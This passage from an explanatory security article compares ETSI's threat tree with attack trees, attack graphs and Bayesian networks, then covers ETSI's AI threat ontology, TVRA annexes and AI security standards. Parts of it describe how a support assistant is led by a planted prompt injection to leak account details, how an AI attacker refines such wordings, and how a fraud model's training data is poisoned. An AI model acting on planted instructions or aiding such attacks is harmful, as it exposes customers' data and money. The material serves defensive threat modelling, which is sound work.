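Every entry in a tree, apart from the one at the top, has exactly one parent. In ETSI's threat tree this means that each threat is of only one kind, and in an attack tree it means that each step serves only one branch. Both trees also leave out much of the order of events, and both stay the same while the system changes. These four assumptions don't cause equal trouble in the two trees:

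| Assumption | ETSI's threat tree | Attack trees |
|---|---|---|
| Every threat has one parent | Applies | Doesn't apply, since entries are steps and not kinds |
| Branches share no steps | Doesn't apply, since there are no steps | Applies when the analyst calculates upwards |
| Order and feedback don't matter | Applies | Applies to plain trees; ordered nodes add order but not feedback |
| The structure stays fixed | Applies, with little harm | Applies, often with more harm |

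### One parent for every threat

Ransomware encrypts a victim's files so that criminals can demand money for the key. An example in ETSI's *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI); AI Threat Ontology and definitions* (2025) places it under denial of service, which is reasonable because the victim can no longer open the files. But encrypting files without permission also modifies data, which ETSI counts as information corruption, and the attacker usually needs unauthorised access first.

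The choice of parent affects what an analyst checks. In ETSI's table of objectives, denial of service endangers only availability. An analyst who placed a ransomware attack under denial of service and read only that row would not be prompted to check whether the attackers had copied the records before encrypting them, as ransomware gangs often do. The rows for denial of service, information corruption and unauthorised access together cover all five objectives.

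The obvious remedy is to let a threat have several parents, but then the diagram is no longer a tree, and someone has to decide how many parents each threat needs. ETSI illustrates the general problem with the potato, which belongs with the nightshades in a classification of plants but also belongs in a classification of foods. The plant classification shows that potatoes are related to tomatoes, but not that they are used in dishes such as poutine.

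ETSI reprints the threat tree in the same document and criticises it, partly because it doesn't easily represent side-channel attacks. In these attacks, an attacker works out a secret from a measurable side effect, such as the power a chip uses while it handles a key. ETSI doesn't explain the difficulty. It may come from the definition of interception as monitoring communication, since a chip that draws power isn't communicating. If so, the hierarchy isn't the cause, and a wider definition or an extra box would solve the problem.

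ETSI also complains that the tree can't capture asymmetric trust. A pupil is expected to trust a teacher, but not the reverse. Similarly, a hospital's computers may install any update that the central server sends, while the server checks everything it receives from them. An attacker who poses as the server can therefore do far more damage than one who poses as a ward computer, yet both attacks appear in the tree as masquerade. Rearranging the tree wouldn't fix this, because trust is a relation between two parts of the system and every line in the tree means "is a kind of". ETSI's answer is an ontology, a set of concepts joined by many named relations.

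### Steps that serve two branches

Suppose an attacker wants to steal a company's customer records, which means reading them and sending them out of the company. An administrator's account is enough for both. The costs are in hundreds of euros:

- Steal the customer records (AND)
  - Read the records (OR)
    - **p**: take over an administrator's account (10)
    - **q**: steal a staff password (6)
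  - Send the records out (OR)
    - **p**: take over an administrator's account (10)
    - **r**: get a file past the outgoing filter (7)

An analyst who calculates upwards from the leaves gets a cost of min(10, 6) = 6 for reading and min(10, 7) = 7 for sending, and adds them to get 13 for the theft. But an attacker who pays 10 for the administrator's account can do both, so the true minimum is 10.

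The calculation goes wrong at "Read the records", where the analyst keeps the 6 and discards the 10, even though the more expensive step would also cover the other branch. Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and colleagues explain that a calculation at one node uses only what lies beneath it, so it can't account for a step that also appears in a neighbouring branch.

The error can also lead the company to spend money in the wrong place. If better protection for administrators doubles the cost of p to 20, the true cost of the cheapest attack rises from 10 to 13. The upward calculation gives 13 before and after, so the protection looks worthless. If the company instead makes staff passwords harder to steal and q rises to 9, the result of the upward calculation rises from 13 to 16, although the attacker can still succeed for 10.

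The upward calculation finds a real attack but may count the cost of the same step twice. It can therefore overstate the cost but never understate it, so any error makes the system look safer than it is.

Probabilities go wrong for a similar reason. Suppose p succeeds with a probability of 0.5 and q and r with 0.2 each, all independently, and the attacker tries everything. Each OR node then has a probability of 1 − (0.5 × 0.8) = 0.6, and the AND node has 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36. In fact the attacker succeeds if p works, or if p fails and both q and r work:

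0.5 + (0.5 × 0.2 × 0.2) = 0.52

The tree understates the risk by almost a third because its two branches are not independent. The three leaves are independent, but whenever p works, both branches succeed.

The calculated probability can also be too high. Suppose a vault opens with any two of three keys, and a thief has an independent 0.5 chance of getting each key. An analyst might draw an OR node with the three possible pairs beneath it. Each pair has a probability of 0.25, so calculating up the tree gives 1 − 0.75³ = 0.58, but the true figure is 0.5 because the pairs share keys. The result is too low when branches of an AND node share steps, and too high when branches of an OR node do. A large tree may contain both, so the analyst can't correct the result with a simple safety margin.

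Counting a step twice is sometimes right. Peterseim and Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg (2025), in *A Unified Compositional View of Attack Tree Metrics*, describe an intruder who must pass a turnstile and then a locked door. A forged badge costs $100 and opens either one. The intruder could instead distract the guard at the turnstile for $30 and follow an employee through the door for $80. The cheapest attack costs $100 if one badge works for both, and $110 if each requires a new badge. The labels on the diagram don't show whether a badge can be reused, so the analyst has to find out.

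### Calculating with shared steps

An analyst can sometimes redraw the tree so that nothing repeats. Every successful theft of the customer records includes either p or both q and r, so an OR node joining p and "q AND r" describes the same attacks. The upward calculation then gives the correct values, 10 and 0.52. But the new tree no longer separates reading from sending, which was a natural way to think about the attack. No arrangement of AND and OR nodes can describe the vault using each key only once.

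The more general solution is to let one node have several parents, so that p appears once with lines to both branches. Computer scientists call the result a directed acyclic graph, and many still call it an attack tree. The drawing makes the sharing visible but does not correct the arithmetic. For that, Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and colleagues turn the graph into a **binary decision diagram**, which asks about one step at a time:

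1. Does the attacker do p? If so, the attack succeeds at a cost of 10.
2. If not, does the attacker do q? If not, the attack fails.
3. If so, does the attacker do r? If so, the attack succeeds at a cost of 6 + 7 = 13. If not, it fails.

The cheapest attack is the path through these questions that reaches a success at the lowest total cost. Each step appears at most once on any path, so its cost is never counted twice.

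But the diagram's size can grow exponentially with the number of leaves, although Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and colleagues point out that such diagrams are usually compact in practice. They also prove that finding the smallest successful attack in a graph with shared steps is NP-hard, even if the graph has only AND and OR nodes, so no method can be fast on every such graph unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. On a proper tree, the upward calculation takes about twice as long when the tree doubles in size.

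Peterseim and Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg describe another approach, which passes more information up the tree. The analyst records the cost of every combination of outcomes instead of one cost for each branch. For the customer records, these costs are 0 for neither branch, 6 for at least reading, 7 for at least sending and 10 for both. The ordinary calculation loses the last figure. But the table doubles in size with every extra branch that has to be recorded jointly with the others.

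The difficulty therefore depends on how much sharing makes the graph differ from a tree. In *Fixed-parameter tractable inference for discrete probabilistic programs, via string diagram algebraisation* (2026), Peterseim and Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg measure this by **treewidth**, which is low for a graph that is nearly a tree. They prove that if the treewidth is below a fixed limit, the time needed to find the minimum cost grows only polynomially with the size of the graph. Whether the method is also faster in practical software remains open.

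Double counting doesn't affect some values. If taking over the administrator's account requires a skill level of 4, it still requires 4 when the analyst counts it twice. Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and colleagues prove that the upward calculation stays correct for minimum skill, and for minimum time if the attacker can work on all the steps at once. This is because these calculations take the highest or lowest value instead of adding values together.

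Shared steps are harder to handle when a tree includes countermeasures or uncertain values. According to *Attack-Defense Trees with Offensive and Defensive Attributes (with Appendix)* (2025), trees with countermeasures have the same double counting and are also NP-hard to calculate. An analyst who is unsure of the leaf values may want to use fuzzy numbers, which are ranges in which some values are more plausible than others. But *Fuzzy quantitative attack tree analysis* (2024) reports that decision diagrams do not work for fuzzy numbers. The analyst may therefore have to choose between representing that uncertainty and using decision diagrams, the standard correction for shared steps.

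ETSI's threat tree has no steps, but an analyst who follows ETSI's method can make a related mistake. ETSI assesses the risk at each stage of a machine-learning system's development independently. If one cloud account holds both the training data and the finished model, a stolen login exposes both. An analyst who scores the two risks separately could miss that a single improvement, such as a stronger login, would reduce both.

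### Order and feedback

ETSI's remaining criticism of its tree concerns composite attacks, which combine several threats. An attacker often needs to intercept data before masquerading as someone else, and may need to masquerade to corrupt data. For example, an outsider might record a nurse's password as it crosses the network, log in as the nurse and change a patient's blood group.

An analyst who rates each threat separately may never consider a sequence of threats, which a classification isn't meant to show. An attack tree can show the sequence, using ordered nodes for steps that must follow one another.

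Ordered nodes can give a wrong total when two of them share a step. Suppose an attacker has to steal a login, then copy some records, then wipe the log, and each step takes a day. An analyst might draw an AND node with two ordered nodes beneath it, "steal, then copy" and "copy, then wipe", each taking two days. If the analyst assumes that the attacker can work on both at once, the upward calculation gives two days for the whole attack, but the three steps take three days in sequence. In 2022, Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and colleagues left open the problem of finding an efficient general method for graphs with both order and sharing. Decision diagrams don't solve it because they don't represent the order of the steps.

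Feedback is even harder to represent in a single hierarchy. *Cyclic Bayesian Attack Graphs* (Matthews, Mace and colleagues, 2020) describes a small company with a web server, some staff computers and a database. An attacker could lure an employee to a malicious website, take over the employee's computer and use it to attack the web server. Or the attacker could break into the web server first and plant malicious code on it to take over the employee's computer, so either machine can be used to reach the other.

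If an attacker can use a web server and a staff computer to take over each other, an attack tree would have "take over a staff computer" beneath "take over the web server", then "take over the web server" beneath that, and so on without end. The analyst has to cut off the repetition somewhere, but the tree can still show any single attack, because an attacker doesn't need to take over the same machine twice. However, the tree needs a separate branch for every order in which the attacker could move between machines, and a large network has far too many to draw.

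### Attack graphs and Bayesian networks

An **attack graph** starts from the system instead of a goal. Software scans a network for known flaws and links each position an attacker could hold, such as control of the web server, to the positions reachable from it. Each position needs to appear only once, even if many routes lead to it, and the links can form a loop.

Eze and colleagues warn that attack graphs grow exponentially with the size of the system and quickly become too large to analyse, so researchers have developed ways to remove the parts that don't matter. The software also finds only what the scan covers, so it may report an outdated web server but won't identify the risk that someone could bribe the administrator.

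Analysts often calculate probabilities by turning an attack graph into a Bayesian network, which records how events affect each other's probabilities. *Exact Inference Techniques for the Analysis of Bayesian Attack Graphs* (Muñoz-González, Sgandurra and colleagues, 2015) argues that Bayesian networks suit attack graphs because an attacker's behavior is uncertain. A Bayesian network handles shared steps correctly, so it would give a probability of 0.52 for the theft of the customer records.

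It can also work backwards from evidence. Suppose the company finds its customer records for sale and knows that the thief used one of the routes in the tree. The probability that somebody took over an administrator's account then rises from 0.5 to 0.5 ÷ 0.52 = 0.96. The company could use this figure to decide where to start looking, but an upward calculation can't provide it.

Bayesian networks can't contain cycles, but the graphs that software generates often do. Some researchers delete the links that lead back, on the assumption that attackers never backtrack. Matthews and colleagues object that a deleted link may be part of an attacker's first route to a machine. In their example, an attacker who starts at the web server needs the link that seems to lead backwards. Deleting it also confuses people who later examine the graph by hand and find a route missing.

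*Bayesian Attack Model for Dynamic Risk Assessment* (2016) unrolls cycles in the graph into separate paths so that no route is lost. It tests this on simulated networks of up to 70 machines with more than 2,000 vulnerabilities. Matthews and colleagues leave the graph as it is and deal with cycles during the calculation. In simulations, their method handled 15,000 nodes, which they equate to at least 750 machines with five vulnerabilities each.

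Speed is a problem even in graphs without circles. In *Efficient Attack Graph Analysis through Approximate Inference*, Muñoz-González, Sgandurra and colleagues (2016) report that exact calculation doesn't scale well. They test an approximate method on graphs with thousands of nodes and find its accuracy acceptable. Analysts can also use a simple formula that treats routes into a node as independent. When routes split and rejoin, the formula is only approximate, as Matthews and colleagues point out, and its error is the same one that gave 0.36 instead of 0.52.

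A Bayesian network also needs many more probabilities than most organisations can measure. Researchers often derive them from CVSS scores, which describe how easy a flaw is to exploit, not how often attackers succeed. The network's estimate may therefore be poor even if it combines these values correctly.

### A structure that stays fixed

This assumption causes few problems for ETSI's threat tree, because the tree's categories are broad enough to cover most new systems. New systems do change the list of assets and weaknesses, but ETSI keeps that list outside the tree.

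An attack tree can become wrong when access to a system changes, even for a few hours. Suppose a hospital lets a supplier connect from outside between two and five in the morning to install an upgrade. During those hours, there is a route into the records that may not be in the tree. If the analyst foresaw the route, the tree can include a leaf for it, marked impossible outside those hours. If the tree has no such leaf, changing its existing values will not represent the route.

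Bayesian networks can take in new evidence, but they don't solve this problem either. If an alarm suggests that an attacker controls the web server, the other probabilities in the model change while the possible routes stay the same, so the supplier's connection would still be missing.

Another option is to rebuild the diagram while the system is running. Eze and colleagues note that researchers have studied generating trees in advance, from documents or brainstorming, but have paid little attention to generating them from attacks in progress. Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues (2026, *Cybersecurity AI*) had a language model repeatedly redraw the attack graph from the logs of a penetration test. In five exercises, 70–90% of the nodes matched those in graphs drawn by human experts. However, most of these researchers work for the company that develops the software, and the graphs had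 only 6 to 15 nodes. Even when the graphs match well, people can't carefully review a diagram that changes every few minutes.

### What the entries refer to

All these remedies depend on knowing when two entries describe the same step. If one analyst writes "take over an administrator's account" and another writes "gain full privileges", readers and software may both fail to detect that the two branches share a step. The criticism by Oliveira and colleagues therefore has practical consequences beyond vocabulary.

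A comparison of attack trees with an existing ontology of risk found that both the nodes and the lines between them are ambiguous. In one example, a thief can get someone's PIN through a "cryptoattack", an AND node with two children: intercepting transactions and exploiting weak encryption. The children could be parts of the attack, causes of it or parts of the thief's plan, among other readings. The arithmetic is the same under each reading, so a calculation won't reveal that two people have understood the tree differently.

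The single goal at the top causes another ambiguity. A burglar may work for a criminal organisation that has its own reasons for the burglary. The tree can show one attacker, or several who share a goal, but it can't show which of them wants what. It also doesn't show who would suffer the loss. Oliveira and colleagues hypothesise that two people who separately drew trees for the same scenario would produce completely different ones.

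They don't think adding more symbols will help much, because each new symbol can be ambiguous too. They propose storing information about attackers, assets, weaknesses and events in a database with defined relations, and extracting an attack tree from it when needed. Each entry would link back to a record of what it means. This would make shared steps easier to find, since branches that share a step would point to the same record. But somebody has to build and maintain the database, and the proposal is based on an analysis of the notation, not a trial with working analysts.

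A smaller organisation could get part of the benefit from ETSI's method, which already requires an inventory of assets, weaknesses and threat agents. If the analyst noted beside each leaf which asset and weakness it involves, a reader could see what "Database" meant and which leaves were the same.

### The case for the plain tree

Oliveira and colleagues accept that attack trees are useful and easy to use. A hospital manager can follow a tree with 20 entries and point out that the night staff share a login, but could do little with a decision diagram or a table of conditional probabilities.

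A plain tree is also easy to review. In the notes from the 2017 *Attack Trees Workshop*, one organisation that handles student loans wanted a method that was written down, repeatable and open to criticism. A one-page tree is at least written down and open to criticism, because a colleague can object to a particular branch without understanding any special mathematics.

An analyst can also finish an attack tree. The work is done when every leaf is simple enough to estimate, which may take a few days. An attack graph with 15,000 nodes is never finished in this way, because nobody will read all of it and the next scan will change it. A system that has not been built yet cannot be scanned at all.

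Large projects can also divide a tree among specialists, as Kordy and colleagues point out, with one team working on the building and another on the software. Shared steps are easiest to miss when the work is divided this way. If both teams include the same administrator, neither will see the overlap from its own branch, so somebody has to compare the leaves when the teams combine the branches.

For a small tree, the check takes minutes. The customer-records tree has four combinations of one way to read and one way to send. If the analyst counts each different step once, p and p costs 10, p and r costs 17, q and p costs 16, and q and r costs 13, so the cheapest attack costs 10. If there are too many combinations to list, software can build a decision diagram from the tree, and the analyst can keep the original drawing for people to read.

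## How ETSI extends its threat tree to AI

ETSI has published new material on AI to accompany its threat tree, but has not added a box for AI to the tree itself. ETSI's *AI Threat Ontology and definitions* (2025) supplements the tree's only relation, "is a kind of", with several others. Two annexes to the TVRA method discuss attacks by and on systems that learn. A separate European standard specifies how developers and operators of AI systems should address threats, but they can comply with it without using the tree or the ontology.

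### Statements instead of branches

ETSI builds the ontology from statements with a subject, a predicate and an object, such as "threat agent enacts threat". Each statement has a reverse form, in this case "threat is enacted by threat agent".

Suppose a bank trains a model to spot fraudulent payments and retrains it every week on recent transactions. A fraudster makes hundreds of small, unusual payments between accounts he controls and confirms each one as genuine, so that the model learns to accept the pattern. He then uses the same pattern to empty other people's accounts. With ETSI's predicates, an analyst could record this attack as follows:

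| Subject | Predicate | Object |
|---|---|---|
| The fraudster | enacts | data poisoning |
| Data poisoning | modifies | the training data |
| The training data | may have | a weakness (nobody checks customers' confirmations) |
| Exploiting the weakness | may lead to | approval of fraudulent payments |
| Checking a sample of confirmations | protects | the training data |

The threat tree classifies data poisoning as a form of information corruption, and therefore of manipulation, but gives no other information about the attack.

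Software can store such statements in RDF, a standard format for them, and use them to answer questions such as which threats modify the training data. If the bank later trains a second model on the same data, the analyst adds one statement linking that model to the data, and a search will then show that the poisoning threatens both models. Oliveira and colleagues proposed this kind of database for attack trees.

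The ontology only partly addresses ETSI's complaints about asymmetric trust and composite attacks, because its core relationships don't include "trusts" or "prepares the way for". Analysts can add their own predicates, but two analysts may choose different words for the same relationship.

ETSI comes closest to AND and OR nodes when it describes the Common Weakness Enumeration, a public list of software weaknesses. ETSI says that a "composite" in that list requires all of its weaknesses to be present and a "chain" requires at least one, but it doesn't apply this distinction to threats.

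ETSI also illustrates an ontology with an equation:

Y = β₀ + β₁X₁ + β₂X₂ + … + βₙXₙ + µ

Y is the subject of the analysis, the Xs are the concepts that affect it, each β is the relationship between a concept and Y, and µ stands for concepts that nobody has identified yet. An analyst can't calculate a risk from this equation, because relationships such as "enacts" and "protects" have no numerical values. But µ is a useful reminder that the list of concepts may be incomplete.

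### Attackers and defences that learn

In the ontology, an AI threat agent is a threat agent that has a data model and can observe, react and learn. For example, a simple program might email the same planted instructions to every company that uses a support assistant. An AI threat agent could check which replies contained account details, drop the wordings that failed and write new versions of those that worked.

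An AI-enabled countermeasure is likewise a special kind of countermeasure that can observe attacks and adapt to them. One example is an email filter that learns from the messages it blocks. An attacker might target the filter by sending it harmless messages that resemble the real attack until it learns to let them through. ETSI describes another approach, in which the attacker floods a security analyst with false alarms to damage the analyst's trust in the AI tool.

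Learning helps an attacker only if there are other ways to carry out the attack. ETSI points out that if there is only one way and the defence stops it, intelligence won't make the attack work. For example, if the support assistant can open only the account of the person writing to it, an attacker can't get into someone else's account by writing a cleverer email.

The definition of an AI threat agent distinguishes it from a virus with fixed behaviour, but not from a human attacker, who can also observe, react and learn. An AI agent differs from a human attacker mainly in speed, scale and cost. The ontology includes none of these, although the TVRA scoring tables cover some.

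ETSI requires analysts to model an AI agent as a threat agent "when in adversarial mode", but doesn't explain what puts it in that mode. For example, a company's support assistant is an asset until it reads an email containing a prompt injection, after which it may start following the attacker's instructions. The TVRA method is useful here because it distinguishes the party that wants an attack, in this case the outsider, from the party that performs it, the assistant. ETSI notes that an AI could also fill both roles and refers readers to Annex K of the method, but that annex doesn't discuss this possibility.

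The ontology covers "weak AI", which ETSI describes as software that performs specific, predefined reasoning tasks. ETSI chose this scope because it expected anything close to independent sentience to be decades away. But a system can fall outside that description without being sentient. For example, a language-model agent that can search files, write code and send messages is already hard to describe as software for specific, predefined tasks.

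### Making a model do, learn or reveal the wrong thing

ETSI groups attacks on AI systems by what the attacker is trying to make the model do wrong:

- **Do**: this is evasion. The attacker controls the input but not the model.
- **Learn**: this is poisoning. The attacker controls the training data or the model, but can get a similar result by editing the code that trains the model.
- **Reveal**: the attacker finds out something about the model or its training data. They may copy the model, reconstruct some of the training examples (**model inversion**) or find out whether a particular example was among them (**membership inference**). If a hospital trained a model only on cancer patients, learning that someone's record was in the data would reveal their diagnosis.

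These groups are easier to use than the threat tree because they direct attention to different parts of the system. The bank can ask who can send inputs to its fraud model, who can change its training data, and who can query it. ETSI also lists five classes of people to consider: data owners, providers of the system or model, providers of training data, consumers and outsiders. One person can belong to several classes. The fraudster, for example, is a consumer who also provides training data whenever he confirms a payment.

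In Annex J of the TVRA method, ETSI places two of the three groups of attacks, "do" and "learn", under manipulation in the older threat tree. It doesn't name a branch for the third group, "reveal".

Learn attacks fit well in the tree because altering training data is a form of information corruption. ETSI notes that poisoning meant to degrade a model's overall performance is "functionally a denial-of-service attack", so it could also go in the denial-of-service branch. This overlap matters little because the information corruption row in ETSI's table of objectives already covers both integrity and availability.

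"Do" attacks are harder to place in ETSI's threat tree. A malware author who changes his own file until a security product accepts it hasn't corrupted anyone else's information or forged a message from another person. The closest entry may be masquerade, if a harmful file can count as an entity pretending to be a harmless one.

Reveal attacks could come under interception or unauthorised access, but neither is an obvious fit. Interception suggests eavesdropping, but someone who copies a model by asking it thousands of questions is a party to the conversation. Unauthorised access fits if the company's policy forbids copying. Classifying reveal attacks that way would put all three groups under manipulation, even though the attacker may not have changed anything.

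The three groups also leave gaps. For example, a support assistant might follow a planted instruction and send one customer's address to another person. ETSI describes a do attack as one that makes the output incorrect, but the address may be correct, so this attack doesn't quite fit. It doesn't fit the description of a reveal attack either, because the address came from the company's customer database, not from the model or its training data. An analyst who reads the definitions strictly could miss an obvious danger of connecting a language model to private records.

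Attacks from different groups can also occur in sequence, since planting a backdoor (learn) prepares for a later evasion attack (do). An attack tree could show this sequence with an ordered node, but ETSI's list only describes it in words.

### What the annexes tell an analyst to do

In an Annex J analysis, AI can replace a human threat agent, be an asset of the system, serve as a countermeasure, or be a specific threat against known weaknesses. One product can have more than one of these roles. The bank's fraud model is an asset because the bank depends on it, and also a countermeasure because it protects customers' money.

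The annex also adds data labels to the list of assets that need protection. Training data often carries labels that explain what each item means, and ETSI warns that these can help an attacker. A stolen table of numbers may be hard to use, but it is much easier to exploit if its columns are marked "account balance" and "date of last fraud check".

Annex K covers applying the method to AI systems in one paragraph. In it, ETSI tells analysts to break an AI system down into assets and relationships, like any other system. They should also assess how likely the system is to change its behaviour over time, and how learned behaviour would affect the risk.

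The first instruction is sensible because an AI system also has servers, passwords and staff, which an attacker may find easier to attack than the model. The second is harder to follow because ETSI doesn't explain how to rate a change that hasn't happened yet. The method requires a new analysis after any change, and the bank's model changes every week, so a strict reader might conclude that the bank needs 52 analyses a year. It would be more practical to decide in advance which changes matter, such as a fall in the share of known frauds that the model catches, and to repeat the analysis when one of them occurs.

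The main text also refers readers to Annexes J and K for the separate stages in developing an attack with AI. Annex J briefly lists gathering data, processing it and applying the results. Neither annex explains how to score the stages, so the analyst has to use the ordinary tables.

### Scoring a poisoning attack

Suppose, without AI, the attack on the bank's model would take an expert up to two months. The fraudster would also need moderate access to the model and restricted information about how the bank retrains it, but only an ordinary computer. The threat level is Moderate, and the impact is 3 because the bank's business depends on stopping fraud.

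ETSI doesn't publish a score for this attack or measurements of how much time and skill AI saves an attacker. The last two columns therefore show what would happen if AI cut the time to a week and the expertise to "proficient". In the last column, the fraudster also has to train an AI tool of his own:

| Factor | Without AI | With a ready-made AI tool | With an AI tool he trains |
|---|---|---|---|
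| Time | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| Expertise | 6 | 3 | 3 |
| Knowledge | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Opportunity | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Equipment | 0 | 0 | 7 |
| **Total** | **20** | **11** | **18** |
| **Likelihood** | **1** | **3** | **2** |
| **Risk** | **3 (major)** | **9 (critical)** | **6 (critical)** |

With a ready-made tool, the risk triples, although nothing about the bank has changed. A smaller drop in the total would also raise the risk, because 20 is the lowest total in its band. If AI only cut the time from two months to one, the total would be 17 and the risk would double to 6. The risk would also double if AI only reduced the expertise needed, or only cut the time to a week. The risk reaches 9 only if the total falls by at least seven points.

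The last column reflects a rule in ETSI's equipment factor. If an attack uses specialist software such as AI, ETSI counts the work of developing training data and applying it to the active system as "bespoke" equipment, which adds 7 points, even if the software runs on an ordinary computer. The rule makes sense for a criminal who has to build and train a model, but it's less clear that it applies to someone who asks a general-purpose model for help. One analyst could therefore give an attack a 9 and another could give the same attack a 6.

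The rule can also make AI appear to protect the bank. If the fraudster trained a tool that only cut the time to one month, the total would rise from 20 to 24, even though the attack wouldn't become harder, because he could still do it without the tool. The analyst should score both routes and keep the easier one, as at an OR node in an attack tree.

Motivation can also change the result. ETSI allows analysts to assume very high motivation for a fully automated attack, reasoning that the software has no other purpose. If the fraudster has limited capability, this assumption raises the threat level from Moderate to Severe. Automation alone would then raise the risk from 3 to 6 in the first column and from 6 to 9 in the last, even if it did not reduce the time or skill needed.

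This assumption is debatable. Attack software may persist indefinitely, but a person still chooses its target, and ETSI accepts that the attack's developer could have any level of motivation. An analyst could also count AI's help twice, first by lowering the points for expertise because AI reduces the expertise an attack requires, and then by rating the fraudster as more capable for having AI. Both changes increase the likelihood, through different tables, and ETSI has no rule to prevent this.

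### Whether AI changes the impact

ETSI claims that an attack's impact is "immutable irrespective of the mode of attack", so AI can increase the risk only by making attacks more likely. Annex J repeats a weaker claim from the ontology's predecessor, that AI is unlikely to change the impact of a successful attack.

The claim is reasonable for a single incident with a fixed result. In one of ETSI's examples, criminals used voice-imitation software to persuade an energy company employee to transfer $240,000. The company would have lost the same amount to a talented human impressionist. The software made it easier to find a convincing voice, which affects the likelihood of such an attack.

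But the claim conflicts with ETSI's own scoring rules. ETSI adds up to 2 points to the impact when an attacker repeats an attack, and the ontology states that AI may dramatically increase the scale of attacks. Suppose a fraud against one customer has an impact of 1 and a likelihood of 3, for a risk of 3. If AI lets the fraudster attack thousands of customers at once, the impact rises to 3 and the risk to 9.

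The actual losses could grow much more than that. If one fraudulent email in a thousand succeeds and each victim loses €500, a fraudster who writes 100 emails by hand steals an average of €50. With software that writes 100,000 equally convincing emails, he steals an average of €50,000. Each victim still loses €500, but a bank that refunds its customers has to pay the total.

AI could also increase the harm from a single attack. One reason ETSI gives for attackers to use AI is that it makes large amounts of data easier to exploit. A thief may not have time to read a million stolen private messages, but could use a language model to search them for blackmail material. ETSI also expects that AI may make it harder to respond to attacks in time. An intruder's software does more damage if it spreads from one computer to the rest of a network before staff notice than if they stop it at the first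 machine.

ETSI could reply that these are different attacks, each with its own fixed impact, and that AI only makes the worse ones more likely. The claim would then hold, but only if every larger result counts as a new attack, which an analyst would still have to add to the list. It's safer to review both likelihood and impact whenever attackers get a new tool. This doesn't change the score for the bank's fraud model, because its impact is already 3.

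The impact can also differ when AI is the target. A hospital can often restore a corrupted database from a backup, but ETSI warns that removing the effect of malicious data from a trained model is extremely difficult without significant retraining, which takes a lot of computing power and reliable data. A developer also cannot simply train a clean copy and look for differences, because two models trained on the same data may not be identical.

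Poisoning can also spread from one model to others. Many developers adapt a model that someone else trained by training it further on their own data, and ETSI notes that this extra training may not remove the poisoning. One successful attack on a popular model could therefore affect companies unknown to the attacker. The model's original developer might leave those companies outside the boundary of its analysis and so rate the impact too low.

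### The baseline requirements

In April 2025 ETSI published a technical specification, TS 104 223, with security requirements for AI systems, including those based on language models. It became a European standard, EN 304 223, in December 2025. In *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security*, the British trade association techUK traces the standard to a British government code of practice and to guidelines by the NCSC and the US cybersecurity agency CISA. National standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to publish or endorse the standard and withdraw any conflicting ones. Slovenia published it on 6 January 2026.

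The third of the 13 principles in ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025) requires developers and operators to analyse threats to their systems. They must repeat the analysis whenever they introduce or change a setting at any stage of the system's life. Developers must also manage the risk from functions that the system doesn't need, such as image processing in a product that handles only text.

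If developers find a threat they can't resolve, they must tell the operators, who must tell the users. This may be the most useful of these requirements for a company that buys its model, because its analysts may have no way to find a weakness in the training data.

The standard is less strict about AI-specific attacks. It uses "shall" for requirements and "should" for recommendations, and it recommends that threat modelling cover attacks such as data poisoning, model inversion and membership inference. A developer could therefore, on a strict reading, leave poisoning out of the threat model and still comply with that provision. But another provision requires developers to design systems that withstand attacks on AI, which would be hard to do without considering poisoning.

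The standard doesn't prescribe any kind of tree or scoring method. Its references include neither the TVRA method nor the ontology, so the bank could comply without classifying its poisoning attack as manipulation or adding up the 20 points.

ETSI's *Guide to Cyber Security for AI Models and Systems* (2025) gives examples of how to meet the requirements in four settings: a chatbot, a fraud-detection system, a company that sells access to a language model, and a small organisation that develops an open one. For each threat, it suggests recording the likelihood, the severity and possible countermeasures. For the fraud-detection system, the company should examine the development environment as well as the running system, because poisoning happens during development and evasion happens during operation.

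For a chatbot that can use other services, such as a booking system, the guide suggests listing every connection and permission, then asking a security specialist what harm the chatbot could do with them. It also recommends considering what would happen if the chatbot used the connections in the wrong order. It offers STRIDE or PASTA, another threat-modelling method, as a template. An attack tree would be a natural way to record the answers, although the guide doesn't suggest one here.

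The guide refers readers who want "complete taxonomies" of threats to three outside sources: the OWASP AI Exchange, MITRE ATLAS and a NIST classification of attacks on machine learning. It mentions the TVRA method and the ontology only in an annex, where it says they provide the metrics for modelling threats. Only the TVRA method does, because the ontology has no scoring system. ETSI's own guide therefore treats the threat tree as background and recommends more detailed lists for everyday work.

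An analyst can easily overlook changes in an AI system, as one of the guide's examples shows. The guide recommends that the fraud-detection company use statistical tests to spot changes in its transactions, since criminals may start to hide their locations. It suggests no monitoring of this kind for the chatbot because users' messages don't train the model. But an outside company provides that model and could update it, which might change the chatbot's behaviour. The baseline standard partly covers this by recommending that developers test a major update as though it were a new model.

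ISO/IEC (2026) published an international standard on the same subject, ISO/IEC 27090, on 14 October 2026, four months after its final draft. According to the abstract on its web page, the standard gives guidance on understanding, detecting and mitigating threats to AI systems throughout their life cycle, including data poisoning and model theft. The abstract also says that established cybersecurity practices remain essential, which is close to Annex K's advice to analyse an AI system like any other.

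## Attack trees for trained models

ETSI's "do", "learn" and "reveal" groups describe what an attacker wants from a model, but not how the attacker would get it. An attack tree can show the steps. Some of these steps take place before the model exists, while its developers are collecting data. Others, such as altering an image to fool a classifier, work only on some images.

### Organising the trees

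*Threat Modeling AI/ML With the Attack Tree* (Hoseini, Suutala and colleagues, 2024) was an early attempt to cover attacks on machine learning systematically. Earlier trees covered only evasion or one company's data. The paper groups attacks by the property they violate: confidentiality, integrity, availability or privacy. The analyst describes the system, lists its assets and rates the risk at each node of the tree to find the overall risk of an attack. Treating privacy separately makes sense because a stolen model mainly harms its owner, while a leaked training record harms the person it describes.

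The drawback is that one attack can violate several properties. Poisoning, for example, can threaten both integrity and availability, so it belongs in two trees, and the analyst has to update both when the developers add a defence. Kiribuchi, Zenitani and Semitsu (2025), in *Securing AI Systems*, criticise NIST's classification of attacks for similar repetition. NIST sorts attacks by type of system and then by the attacker's objective, so model poisoning (tampering with the model itself) has three identification numbers. *Securing AI Systems* sorts attacks by technique instead, which gives eleven main types.

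Another option is to follow the order in which developers build the system. Mauri and Damiani, in *STRIDE-AI*, a 2021 conference paper, list the assets at each stage of a model's life cycle and ask how each could fail. These are some of their answers:

| Stage | Asset | Possible failure | Properties at stake |
|---|---|---|---|
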